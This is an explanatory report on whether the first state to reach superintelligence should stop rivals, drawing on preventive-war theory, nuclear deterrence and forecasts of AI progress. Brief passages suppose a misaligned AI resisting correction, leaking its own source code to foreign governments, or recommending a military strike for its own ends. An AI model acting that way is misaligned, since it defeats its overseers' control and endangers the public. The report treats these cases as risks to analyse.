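# Should the first state to reach superintelligence stop its rivals from reaching it?

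## What is the choice, and how near is it?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and weapons design. Nobody has built it, but some of the world's richest companies are trying to, and there is a growing security literature on what would happen if one country had it before the others.

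The choice arises when one state, the leader, has a working superintelligence and another, the rival, is still some months or years behind. The leader can act to stop the rival from finishing. It can wait and see what the rival does with whatever it builds. Or it can bargain, offering, say, a share of the benefits or a promise of safety in return for limits on the rival's programme. If the leader waits long enough, the rival will catch up and it will be too late to stop it. The United States and China are the usual example, and authors writing in English mostly put the United States in front, but the choice doesn't depend on which state leads. A fair test of any argument for stopping the rival is whether it still persuades when the names are swapped.

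Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. Many people expect it to come before superintelligence. The gap may be short if there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and so make progress faster and faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI could improve software, the quality of AI chips and the capacity to manufacture them. If such an explosion happens, a three-month lead might mean an enormous lead in ability. Otherwise, the rival may reach superintelligence while the leader is still finding out what its own system can be used for.

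A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and may resist correction. This risk is a reason for the leader to stop its rival, which might build a superintelligence it cannot control and endanger everyone. But the leader's own system might also be misaligned, and that would be a more pressing problem than the rival.

### Prevention and pre-emption

Preventive action is meant to stop a threat that may arise later, by any means from trade denial to war. Pre-emption is the use of force against an attack believed to be imminent. If the leader learns that its rival has started a training run that could produce a superintelligence in a year, bombing the data centre would be prevention, and so would cutting off the rival's supply of chips. If the leader learns that the rival's forces have orders to bring down the leader's power grid tonight, striking first would be pre-emption.

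Pre-emption and prevention require different evidence. A state that pre-empts has to be right about what an enemy is about to do. A state that acts preventively has to be right about what a rival will be able to do later and how it would choose to use that ability, a choice the rival itself may not yet know.

Almost everything a leader might do about a rival's AI programme is prevention. This is easy to forget during an intelligence explosion, when a rival might be a week away from superintelligence. The capability would be imminent, but a leader that struck then would still be guessing whether the rival would attack.

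### Acting from in front and acting from behind

Much of the literature is about a different actor, a state that has no superintelligence and wants to prevent a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use "preventive action" for what frightened states might do when somebody else is about to gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning dominance so complete that it upsets even the nuclear balance. Their proposed deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rests on threats to sabotage any such bid. Rendall and colleagues likewise ask whether states that feared a decisive loss of power would go to war to avoid it.

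The leader already has a monopoly on superintelligence and wants to keep it. The best-known plan of roughly this kind comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, use part of its lead to work on safety, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seemed to assume that China would not launch a preventive war before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States could afterwards either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

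Arguments about a state that is behind in the race do not automatically apply to the state that is ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would go to war from behind because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may fail to stop the programme, and it is hard to picture a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. A leader with a superintelligence running in its own data centres will not think it is science fiction, and its cyberattacks would presumably be much better than today's. But the rival would still have its nuclear weapons, and much depends on the separate question of whether a superintelligence could do anything about them.

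The stakes also differ. A state that is behind may lose its independence if it does nothing, while a leader that does nothing at first loses only its monopoly on superintelligence. That may turn out to be a grave loss, but somebody has to show why, and they cannot do so by citing the weaker state's fears.

### How a rival could succeed

The obvious route to superintelligence for a rival is its own research, which takes chips, electricity, skilled people and time. It also takes the desire to get there, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has shown it. At least in public, they argue, China is not clearly talking or acting as though it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They point out that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. Even if a rival is indifferent now, it is unlikely to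 stay so once the leader has shown that superintelligence is possible.

Stealing an AI system is quicker than developing one. The core of a trained system is its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, which are stored in files. Anyone who copies these files and has enough chips can run the system without repeating the research. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite therefore think that espionage could make any lead short-lived.

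Rivals can learn from leaked ideas as well as leaked files. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. METR reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If passages in a safety study can help a competitor, a state that wants to keep a monopoly must guard far more than one set of files.

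A developer can also give its model's weights away, as several companies do with "open-weight" models that anyone may download and run. A leader that wanted a monopoly would not knowingly allow the release of a superintelligence, but weaker open models leave rivals with less to develop themselves. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. They also quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that the leader's own AI, if misaligned, might send copies of its source code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that have little to lose.

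The route a rival takes to superintelligence determines where the leader would have to act to stop it. The leader can do a good deal at home to prevent theft and open release, through better security and law, without having to harm anyone abroad. It has no such option against a rival that succeeds through its own research, and the hard arguments concern this case.

### Whose superintelligence?

To say that a state reaches superintelligence is to assume that its government controls the system, but private companies build today's leading systems. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several "AI Manhattan Projects" were already under way with corporate money, whereas the original Manhattan Project belonged to the American government from the start. A state faces the choice only if its government knows that the system exists, can direct its use, and can stop the company from selling or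 publishing it.

At present the American government has only part of this. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) explains that developers let intelligence agencies screen new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) before release, but under a voluntary partnership, not an industry-wide mandate. Most of what outsiders know about the technology and its risks comes from the companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Screening before release may also come late. The METR study covered several models that Anthropic had trained between July and October 2026 and was using internally but had not released. A first superintelligence might well spend its early months being used inside a company too, while the government that supposedly "has" it knows little about it.

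Governments could close this gap by contracting with the companies, compelling them by law or taking over their projects. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a publicly backed "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The rest of this report assumes that governments have some such control by the time they face the choice. China needs the same assumption, because its leading models also come from companies.

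### How near is it?

The shortest forecasts are very recent. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was the main author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all." Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him alongside Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Mother Jones adds that even among people who fear the worst from AI, most think the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

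Such forecasts change a lot. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that by the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's group had delayed its date for superintelligence to 2034, and that he said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Less than a year later, he was again predicting the intelligence explosion for 2027.

The most influential new evidence is the METR study. METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models on a composite of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributes most of the speed-up to AI assistance and finds that human researchers are still in control. The Indian Express reports these figures in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Because of redactions, outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. OpenAI then published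 richer data on its own research and found only a small increase on a similar measure, Mother Jones reports. Sceptics also point out that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. A doubled rate of progress is also not yet an explosion, which would require each improvement to keep making the next one come faster.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives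 roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

That survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a higher bar than matching capable humans, though still short of superintelligence. There is also some reason to think the panel underestimates AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, and experts by less. In the survey itself, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached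 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This counts against treating 2050 as the cautious estimate, although underestimating progress on software tests does not prove the experts wrong about every office job.

Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a newer but small survey, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026. The survey defined AGI more loosely, as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a broad range of intellectual tasks. On that definition, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years, yet 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. They were more reserved about superintelligence, which 20.6% put six to ten years away and 12.7% more than 25 years away.

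Much of the gap between "already here" and 2050 therefore comes from differing definitions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes the same complaint about the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining what would count. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of forecaster, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none was especially reliable. None of these forecasts estimates when a second state would succeed, which is what the leader would most want to know, but they do bear on how much time there is to prepare. If Kokotajlo is right, the first leader will have to choose with whatever treaties and safeguards exist next year.

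### The answers people give

One answer is that the leader should stop any rival from reaching superintelligence, by force if threats and export controls fail, because the chance will not come again. In a milder version, close to Aschenbrenner's, the leader protects its lead and uses the time to negotiate from strength. Others would let the rival succeed and rely on deterrence, inspection and agreed limits, much as nuclear powers do with one another. Still others, including Rendall and colleagues, think states should cooperate on safety and avoid the race that produces a leader in the first place.

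## Would being first give a state the power to stop the others?

Many writers assume that the first superintelligence would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means advantages sufficient for a project to achieve complete world domination. Whether a leader would gain such an advantage depends on how long its lead lasts, how fast AI improves in that time, how quickly the leader can turn better AI into usable power, and whether any amount of AI can overcome a rival's nuclear weapons.

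### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares the length of the lead with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. According to Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasts ten years, a rival that is one year behind goes through most of it alongside the leader. If it lasts a month, the leader finishes before that rival begins. In intermediate cases, the rival starts its own takeoff before the leader reaches superintelligence but is still far weaker when the leader gets there, because progress has been accelerating.

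Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), quotes Bostrom as saying that the winner would have the opportunity to "parlay its lead into permanent control by disabling the competing projects."

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI takes over most of the research, and that research then goes ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken 6 × 10 = 60 months at the old pace. That is five years, longer than ChatGPT has existed. Without the speed-up, the leader would have made only six months of progress.

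In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a good objection to Bostrom's picture of a small project taking over the world, but it is much weaker against a state, because a country that produced a quarter of the world's output would only have to triple its own output to match everyone else combined.

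A gradual takeoff might also give the first state enough power to stop the others. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that it could, but he later added that the original argument "made a big mistake". *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* still finds a reasonable chance of such an advantage, because a company could hoard its ideas and would need to do so for only a few years or even months. Hoarding costs money, since a company that doesn't sell its innovations may lose out to competitors that do. A state could afford hoarding more easily because it can pay for the research out of taxes.

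### What the arithmetic leaves out

The rival's own weaker AI would presumably speed it up before it reached the leader's starting point, whereas the example has it working at the old pace until then. If this help doubles its speed, the rival needs three months instead of six to get there, and the leader gains two and a half years of progress in that time instead of five. From then on both sides work at ten times the old pace, and the rival stays three calendar months behind. Those months will represent more and more progress if the pace keeps rising, and less if it levels off, perhaps because the leader runs short of chips.

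Espionage could remove the lead altogether, however much progress the leader has made. Bostrom expected that a rival who could watch the leader closely would still need months to switch to the leader's approach. A reader of Grace's post asked why the rival couldn't just run the leader's code. That seems possible with today's systems, because their weights can be stolen. After such a theft, the leader would be ahead only in how many chips it has, and so in how many copies it can run.

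The most important omission is the time it takes to turn an idea into something that works. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of a brilliant AI design for drone swarms. People would still have to set up the factories and make many small decisions about production, and then the armed forces would have to learn to use the drones. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, who writes on deterrence, assumes that countries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely into their economies and militaries. Wu points out that the atomic bomb took nearly seven years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first test in July 1945.

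Suppose a new weapon normally takes a year to design and two years to build, test and deploy. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the design takes about five weeks, but the other two years remain. A rival that reaches superintelligence six months after the leader will have had it for more than a year and a half when the weapon is ready. The leader may still get the weapon first, but too late to stop the rival from reaching superintelligence. A superintelligence might well speed up the building and testing too, with better robots and simulations, but the two years would have to shrink to less than five months for the weapon to be ready in time.

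Software takes much less time to deploy. The leader could use a new method of breaking into computer networks within days of finding it, so cyberattack is probably the first power it would gain over a rival.

Whether the lead is long enough therefore depends on how long it takes to gain power, which may be much longer than it takes to gain intelligence. *The Polarity Problem*, which deals with power-seeking AI systems rather than states, similarly suggests that one might expect a single winner if the first system gains power quickly compared with the lag before the second. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, warns that turning AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable. The rival also has the easier task because, as Wu notes, it doesn't have to dominate anyone and can spend its time on whatever would block the leader's attempt.

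### How long is the lead now?

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and is produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. Since 2023 every model at the frontier of this index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These figures use data up to about the end of 2025, and the scores behind them are imprecise. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max 145.3, but their confidence intervals overlap.

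Epoch AI found more recently that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this gap gives some indication of how far China is behind, but it leaves out any models that Chinese companies keep closed.

Even the number of months depends on the method. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take nearly seven months, not four. The newsletter writer scaling01 explains how such differences can arise in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Scores jump when new models come out, so a lagging model rarely matches an earlier leader's score exactly. One can count back to the leader that scored just above it or just below it, or draw a smooth line through the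 data, and each method gives a different answer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computers, an ability that is narrower and closer to military power. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the better of the two, GLM-5.2, did about as well as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

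AISI cautions that its result does not show whether open models will match the large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A later test suggests that open models may take a while to do so. AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

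Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, by contrast, describes the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). This may still be consistent with Epoch's finding, because a few percent on a test can correspond to a lead of many months if the remaining questions are hard.

All these figures compare models that companies have released or handed over for testing, so they omit any used only internally. They also don't count chips, and they can't be used to predict what will happen to the gap once AI does most of the research. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. If the lead stays between four months and a year or so, the leader could stop its rival only with what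 it can build and use within that time.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A rival with a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate, can destroy the leader's cities even after losing on every battlefield. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons keep it quite safe from invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a country that grew much richer than its neighbour could usually build an army to conquer it. Fearon argues that even enormous economic growth from AI would not give a country that option against a nuclear-armed state.

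Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, think a superintelligence might be able to neutralise nuclear deterrents, for example through superhuman cyberattacks. They mention this as a reason not to race, and do not work out how the attacks would succeed. Aschenbrenner's plan seems to need a similar capability, at least if the United States is to disarm China without unacceptable losses. It is reasonable to take the possibility seriously, because second-strike forces are secure as a result of certain problems being hard, such as detecting a submarine in noisy data, and a superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at most hard problems.

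Fearon replies that people who are allowed to credit AI with any power they can imagine will always win this argument. He asks instead what even a superintelligence could not do. If a general privately flips a coin to choose between two routes of attack, no AI can predict the route, because it lacks the information. Fearon thinks a state trying to disarm a nuclear power would face similar limits on what its AI could know, as well as the physical difficulty of the job.

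**Submarines and mobile launchers.** A disarming strike would have to find the rival's missile submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and any buried weapons, and destroy them all at about the same time. AI could help by combining data from many sensors. But Fearon points out that the strike would also rely on thousands of machines and people working exactly as planned, without a full rehearsal. He draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining the sensor data may be too hard for any computer, and that decoys can make it harder still. If submarines did become easy to find at sea, Fearon adds, countries could move them to large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy's submarine hunters can't follow.

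A made-up example shows how hard it is to disarm a nuclear rival with a first strike. Suppose the rival has 200 launchers, and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one before it fires. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or only 13%. If the leader also has a missile defence that stops 90% of whatever is fired, each launcher has one chance in a thousand of getting a missile through, and the chance that none does rises to 82%. The strike and the defence together therefore protect the leader far better than either would alone. But the leader would still be accepting an almost one-in-five risk of a nuclear explosion on its territory, based on percentages that nobody has been able to check. A single fault that affected many weapons at once could make the real odds much worse.

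**Missile defence.** Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence is even less likely than a disarming strike. The attacker can use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, and add more cheap decoys than the defender can track. It can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently partly out of concern about American missile defences. A government might also be able to smuggle a few small nuclear devices into a country, since smugglers already bring in large quantities of drugs.

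**Attacks on command systems.** The leading state might instead try to cut the rival's leaders off from their weapons, or disable the weapons through their software. This seems more promising for AI because it needs no fleet of new hardware. Fearon notes that nuclear systems are already partly air-gapped (physically separate from outside networks) and that states could take this much further. Submarines and some mobile launchers must receive their orders by radio or sound, but strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could protect those messages. The command system would also be disabled only temporarily, so the leading state would then have to attack the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, but he regards mind control on that scale as fanciful.

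Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds it almost impossible to imagine rational policymakers attempting a disarming strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. He also expects the first military AIs to have blind spots that an enemy could find and exploit.

A government that could lose several cities needs great confidence before it strikes, and Fearon gives good reasons to think it couldn't get that confidence. He is less convincing about timing, because the rival's countermeasures also take time to build. If the rival starts only when the leader's superintelligence appears, it may have to rely on the forces it already has. Fearon's argument also covers only states with "well-postured" nuclear forces. Mueller notes that China's force is smaller than America's, so the temptation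 to try a disarming strike may be greater for an American leader than for a Chinese one. A rival worried about such a strike has good reason to start building decoys now.

Mueller argues that deterrence depends more on what decision-makers believe about AI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly believed it could disarm its rival might attack and lose its own cities in the retaliation.

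### From no advantage to a decisive one

The leader might have no usable advantage, because its lead could end before it had built anything, leaving it with a few months of better advice and software. With a longer lead or a faster takeoff, it might be able to spy on the rival almost at will and disrupt its computer networks for a while. Given some years, it could have an economy and conventional forces far beyond anyone else's. Fearon thinks this would help it defeat states without nuclear weapons and perhaps seize marginal territory from those that have them, but not conquer them. Weisiger adds that in battle the enemy concentrates on destroying any innovation that gives the other side an advantage, so even a superior AI-run force would need constant resupply. To have a decisive advantage, the leader would need to be able to defeat the rival's second strike or control the people who would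 order it.

A leader may not need a decisive advantage to stop a rival's AI programme, because halting work at a number of data centres is a much smaller task than dominating the world. But a rival whose nuclear forces are intact can threaten to use them. Fearon compares such confrontations to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The balance of interests then matters at least as much as the balance of forces, and a rival that thought its independence depended on getting superintelligence would accept a very high risk.

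The leading state could partly test whether it had the power to stop its rivals. It could have its AI attack copies of a rival's networks, or search for the state's own submarines while their crews tried to hide. If the AI couldn't find submarines whose design and habits it knew, it probably couldn't find a rival's. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because the rival may have decoys and procedures that the leading state has never seen.

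The leader could also ask its AI for the odds that a disarming strike would succeed, but there are no past disarming strikes to check the answer against. Fearon warns that it would be very difficult to tell a better forecast from a highly misleading one. If the AI were misaligned, it might recommend an attack for its own reasons.

Finally, the leader would need to know how far behind the rival was. CNAS notes that the arrival of AGI might be neither sudden nor observable, and the same could be true of a rival's superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe expect doubts about the size and durability of a lead to make governments less inclined to act dramatically. That is plausible, but settling those doubts takes time. A government with a six-month lead that spends three months on tests uses up half its lead.

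## Why might a state that is ahead attack one that is behind?

According to the theory of preventive war, a stronger state might attack because it expects to be weaker later and can't rely on its rival's promises about how the rival will behave then. It might do so even though it would seem to have the least to fear and can usually get much of what it wants by asking.

### The commitment problem

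Wars destroy lives and wealth, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, describes a country, Strongland, that has an 80% chance of beating its neighbour Weakville in a war. If Weakville gives up about 80% of what they are disputing, each side gets roughly what it could expect from a war, without fighting one.

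Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments fight. They may know things about their own strength or determination that they have reason to hide or exaggerate. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once it is stronger.

Suppose Weakville will be as strong as Strongland next year. Weakville can give Strongland 80% of the disputed land today and promise to keep that division. But next year it will be able to demand half, and Strongland will have to agree or fight at much worse odds. If Strongland expects to lose enough from this, it does better to fight now.

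A declining state can go to war even if the two governments understand each other perfectly and it doesn't expect to be attacked. Fearon argues that it fears the peace it will have to accept when the other side has grown stronger. His example is the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a lot of bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil. Similarly, the leading state might attack a rival's AI programme without believing that the rival would ever attack it. It would only have to expect worse terms on trade, territory and everything else the two countries argue about.

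German leaders had this kind of fear in 1914, when Russian military power was growing. In principle, Russia could have avoided a war by promising not to push too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims that the fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the First World War by itself. If that is typical, a state that leads in AI is most likely to attack when it is already in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

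In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dominant military powers typically start major wars because they expect a deep and unavoidable decline. The danger is greatest when a state has the best armed forces but a smaller economy or fewer long-run resources than its rival. By this argument, either the United States or China could have a motive to attack if it were ahead. The United States might worry about China's factories, and China might worry that the United States and its allies could still make better chips.

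### A worked example

Suppose the leader and the rival are dividing something that is worth 1 to the leader in the present and D in the whole of the future. The leader would win a war now with probability p1 and a war later with probability p2. A war now would cost it c, and the winner would take everything for good. By attacking, the leader can expect

p1(1 + D) − c.

If the leader keeps the peace, the rival can give it everything today, which is worth 1. But the rival can't credibly promise that the leader will get more in the future than it could win by fighting then, which is worth D × p2 if the costs of a later war are ignored. The leader therefore does better by attacking if

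p1(1 + D) − c > 1 + D × p2.

Equivalently, c must be less than D(p1 − p2) − (1 − p1). By acting early, the leader gains D(p1 − p2), the drop in its chance of winning multiplied by the weight of the future. It must weigh this gain against 1 − p1, the small chance of losing a war today.

If p1 is 0.95, p2 is 0.5 and D is 10, the leader expects 10.45 − c from attacking and 6 from peace. It does better by attacking if its losses from the war, c, are less than 4.45. That is about 40% of 11, the value of everything in dispute now and later.

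Attacking can become a mistake if the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Suppose the leader would lose 1 unit of value in an ordinary war and a further 20 if the rival retaliated. A loss of 20 is nearly twice the value of everything in dispute, which is reasonable if the dispute is about territory and influence and the retaliation destroys the leader's own cities. Attacking is then a mistake if the chance of retaliation is above about 17%. The imaginary disarming strike in the previous section carried an 18% risk even with missile defence.

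**Comparison with Fearon and Powell.** Fearon also counts the cost of a later war. In his model, the rival makes the demands once it is stronger, and it can demand more because it knows the leader wants to avoid that cost. A high cost of war therefore discourages the leader from attacking now, but it also increases what the rival can demand later. With the numbers above, and a later war as costly as one now, the leader attacks if the cost is below 9.45.

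*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the declining state the better bargaining position. That state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction of the prize instead of causing a fixed loss. With the same numbers, the leader attacks if the fraction is below about 29%, which amounts to an expected loss to the leader of about 3. So the threshold of 4.45 could instead be anywhere from 3 to 9.45, depending on which state would have the stronger position in later bargaining.

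In all these versions, war settles the contest permanently, but an attack on a rival's data centres might only delay the rival. If the delay covered a fifth of the future, the leader would keep its advantage over 2 units of value instead of 10, and the attack would be worthwhile only if the leader lost less than 0.85 units by attacking. The leader would face the same choice again once the rival had rebuilt.

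How quickly the rival would catch up also matters. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift of power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would together lose by fighting. A rival that would catch up within weeks of its own intelligence explosion is therefore more likely to provoke an attack than one that would take decades. But the leader needs warning to attack early. If the rival has already stolen the leader's weights and is running them, most of the shift has happened and it is too late for an early attack.

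### What would make a promise believable?

The rival may be able to prevent an attack by proving that it will not become strong, even though it can't credibly promise to behave well if it does. Suppose an attack would reduce the leader's payoff by only 1, so that the leader would attack given the numbers above. The rival then accepts limits on its AI programme, and inspectors can verify that these keep the leader's later chance of winning at 85%. War would give the leader 10.45 − 1 = 9.45, while peace would give it 1 + 8.5 = 9.5, so it no longer has a reason to attack.

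The rival gains too. It gets nothing in the present but keeps 15% of the future, worth 1.5. In a war it could expect only 5% of 11, or 0.55, before counting its own losses. Fearon points out that a rising state may therefore want to limit its own new strength. He thinks the old European practice of "compensation" worked similarly, because a state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains that kept the balance.

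Verified limits remove the commitment problem only if inspectors can catch cheating while the leader still has its advantage. The section on living with a rival's success covers whether they could do so with AI. The rival also has to believe that the leader won't use its permanent lead to take the remaining 15%. In the example, that share depends on the rival's remaining ability to fight, so a rival that keeps its nuclear weapons can accept limits on its AI with less fear than one without them.

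The leader would also have to be careful about what it offered in return for the rival's restraint. Fearon describes a related commitment problem that arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. A leader that offered chips or access to its superintelligence might likewise give the rival the means to break the agreement.

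Powell finds that such concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts the balance only slightly, but a large, sudden shift can. For example, if war would destroy 10% of what is at stake, war is certain only if a concession changes the chance of winning by at least about 11 percentage points. The leader could share medicines, money or limited access to its AI a little at a time, and stop if the rival cheated. It could not do this with the AI's weights, because a rival that has copied them can keep them.

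Two states can also keep the peace in ways that leave both worse off than full cooperation would. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds trade barriers to the usual model. These barriers shrink what the two states have to divide, which may weaken the declining state's reason to fight, but they do not slow the rival's rise. Export controls on AI chips differ because they are meant to slow the rival.

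### How much would the leader lose?

The threshold of 4.45 applies when the rival's success cuts the leader's chance of winning from 95% to 50%. Changing only the size of that drop can change the threshold greatly.

| Leader's chance of winning after the rival succeeds | Attack pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 85% | 0.95 |
| 70% | 2.45 |
| 50% | 4.45 |
| 20% | 7.45 |

A leader might stay near the top of the table if it kept improving its AI and had already used it to build better weapons and a larger economy. In the 50% row the rival has caught up completely, and in the 20% row it has overtaken the leader, perhaps because it has more electricity and factories.

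Nuclear weapons affect the leader's odds of winning a war both before and after its rival reaches superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly from what they call "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. Under subnuclear dominance, the leader can't conquer a well-armed nuclear rival even while only the leader has superintelligence. Its chance of winning an all-out war is therefore far below 95% from the start, so it has much less to lose when the rival catches up.

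Fearon, whose 1995 article is the basis for much of this theory, doubts that it applies to AI in this way, because he expects nuclear deterrence to survive. In his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he concludes that if it does, getting AGI first is unlikely to bring a sudden leap in military advantage, which removes most of the case for panic or highly dangerous policies.

If the leader has a strategic monopoly, it can defeat the rival now but not after the rival reaches superintelligence too. The result might then be something like today's balance, in which neither country can conquer the other. The leader would keep its independence but lose its power to dominate, and that loss would matter much more to a government that wanted to run the world than to one that wanted to be safe. The case for attacking is therefore strongest for governments that seek domination, which are also the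 ones others would least like to see win.

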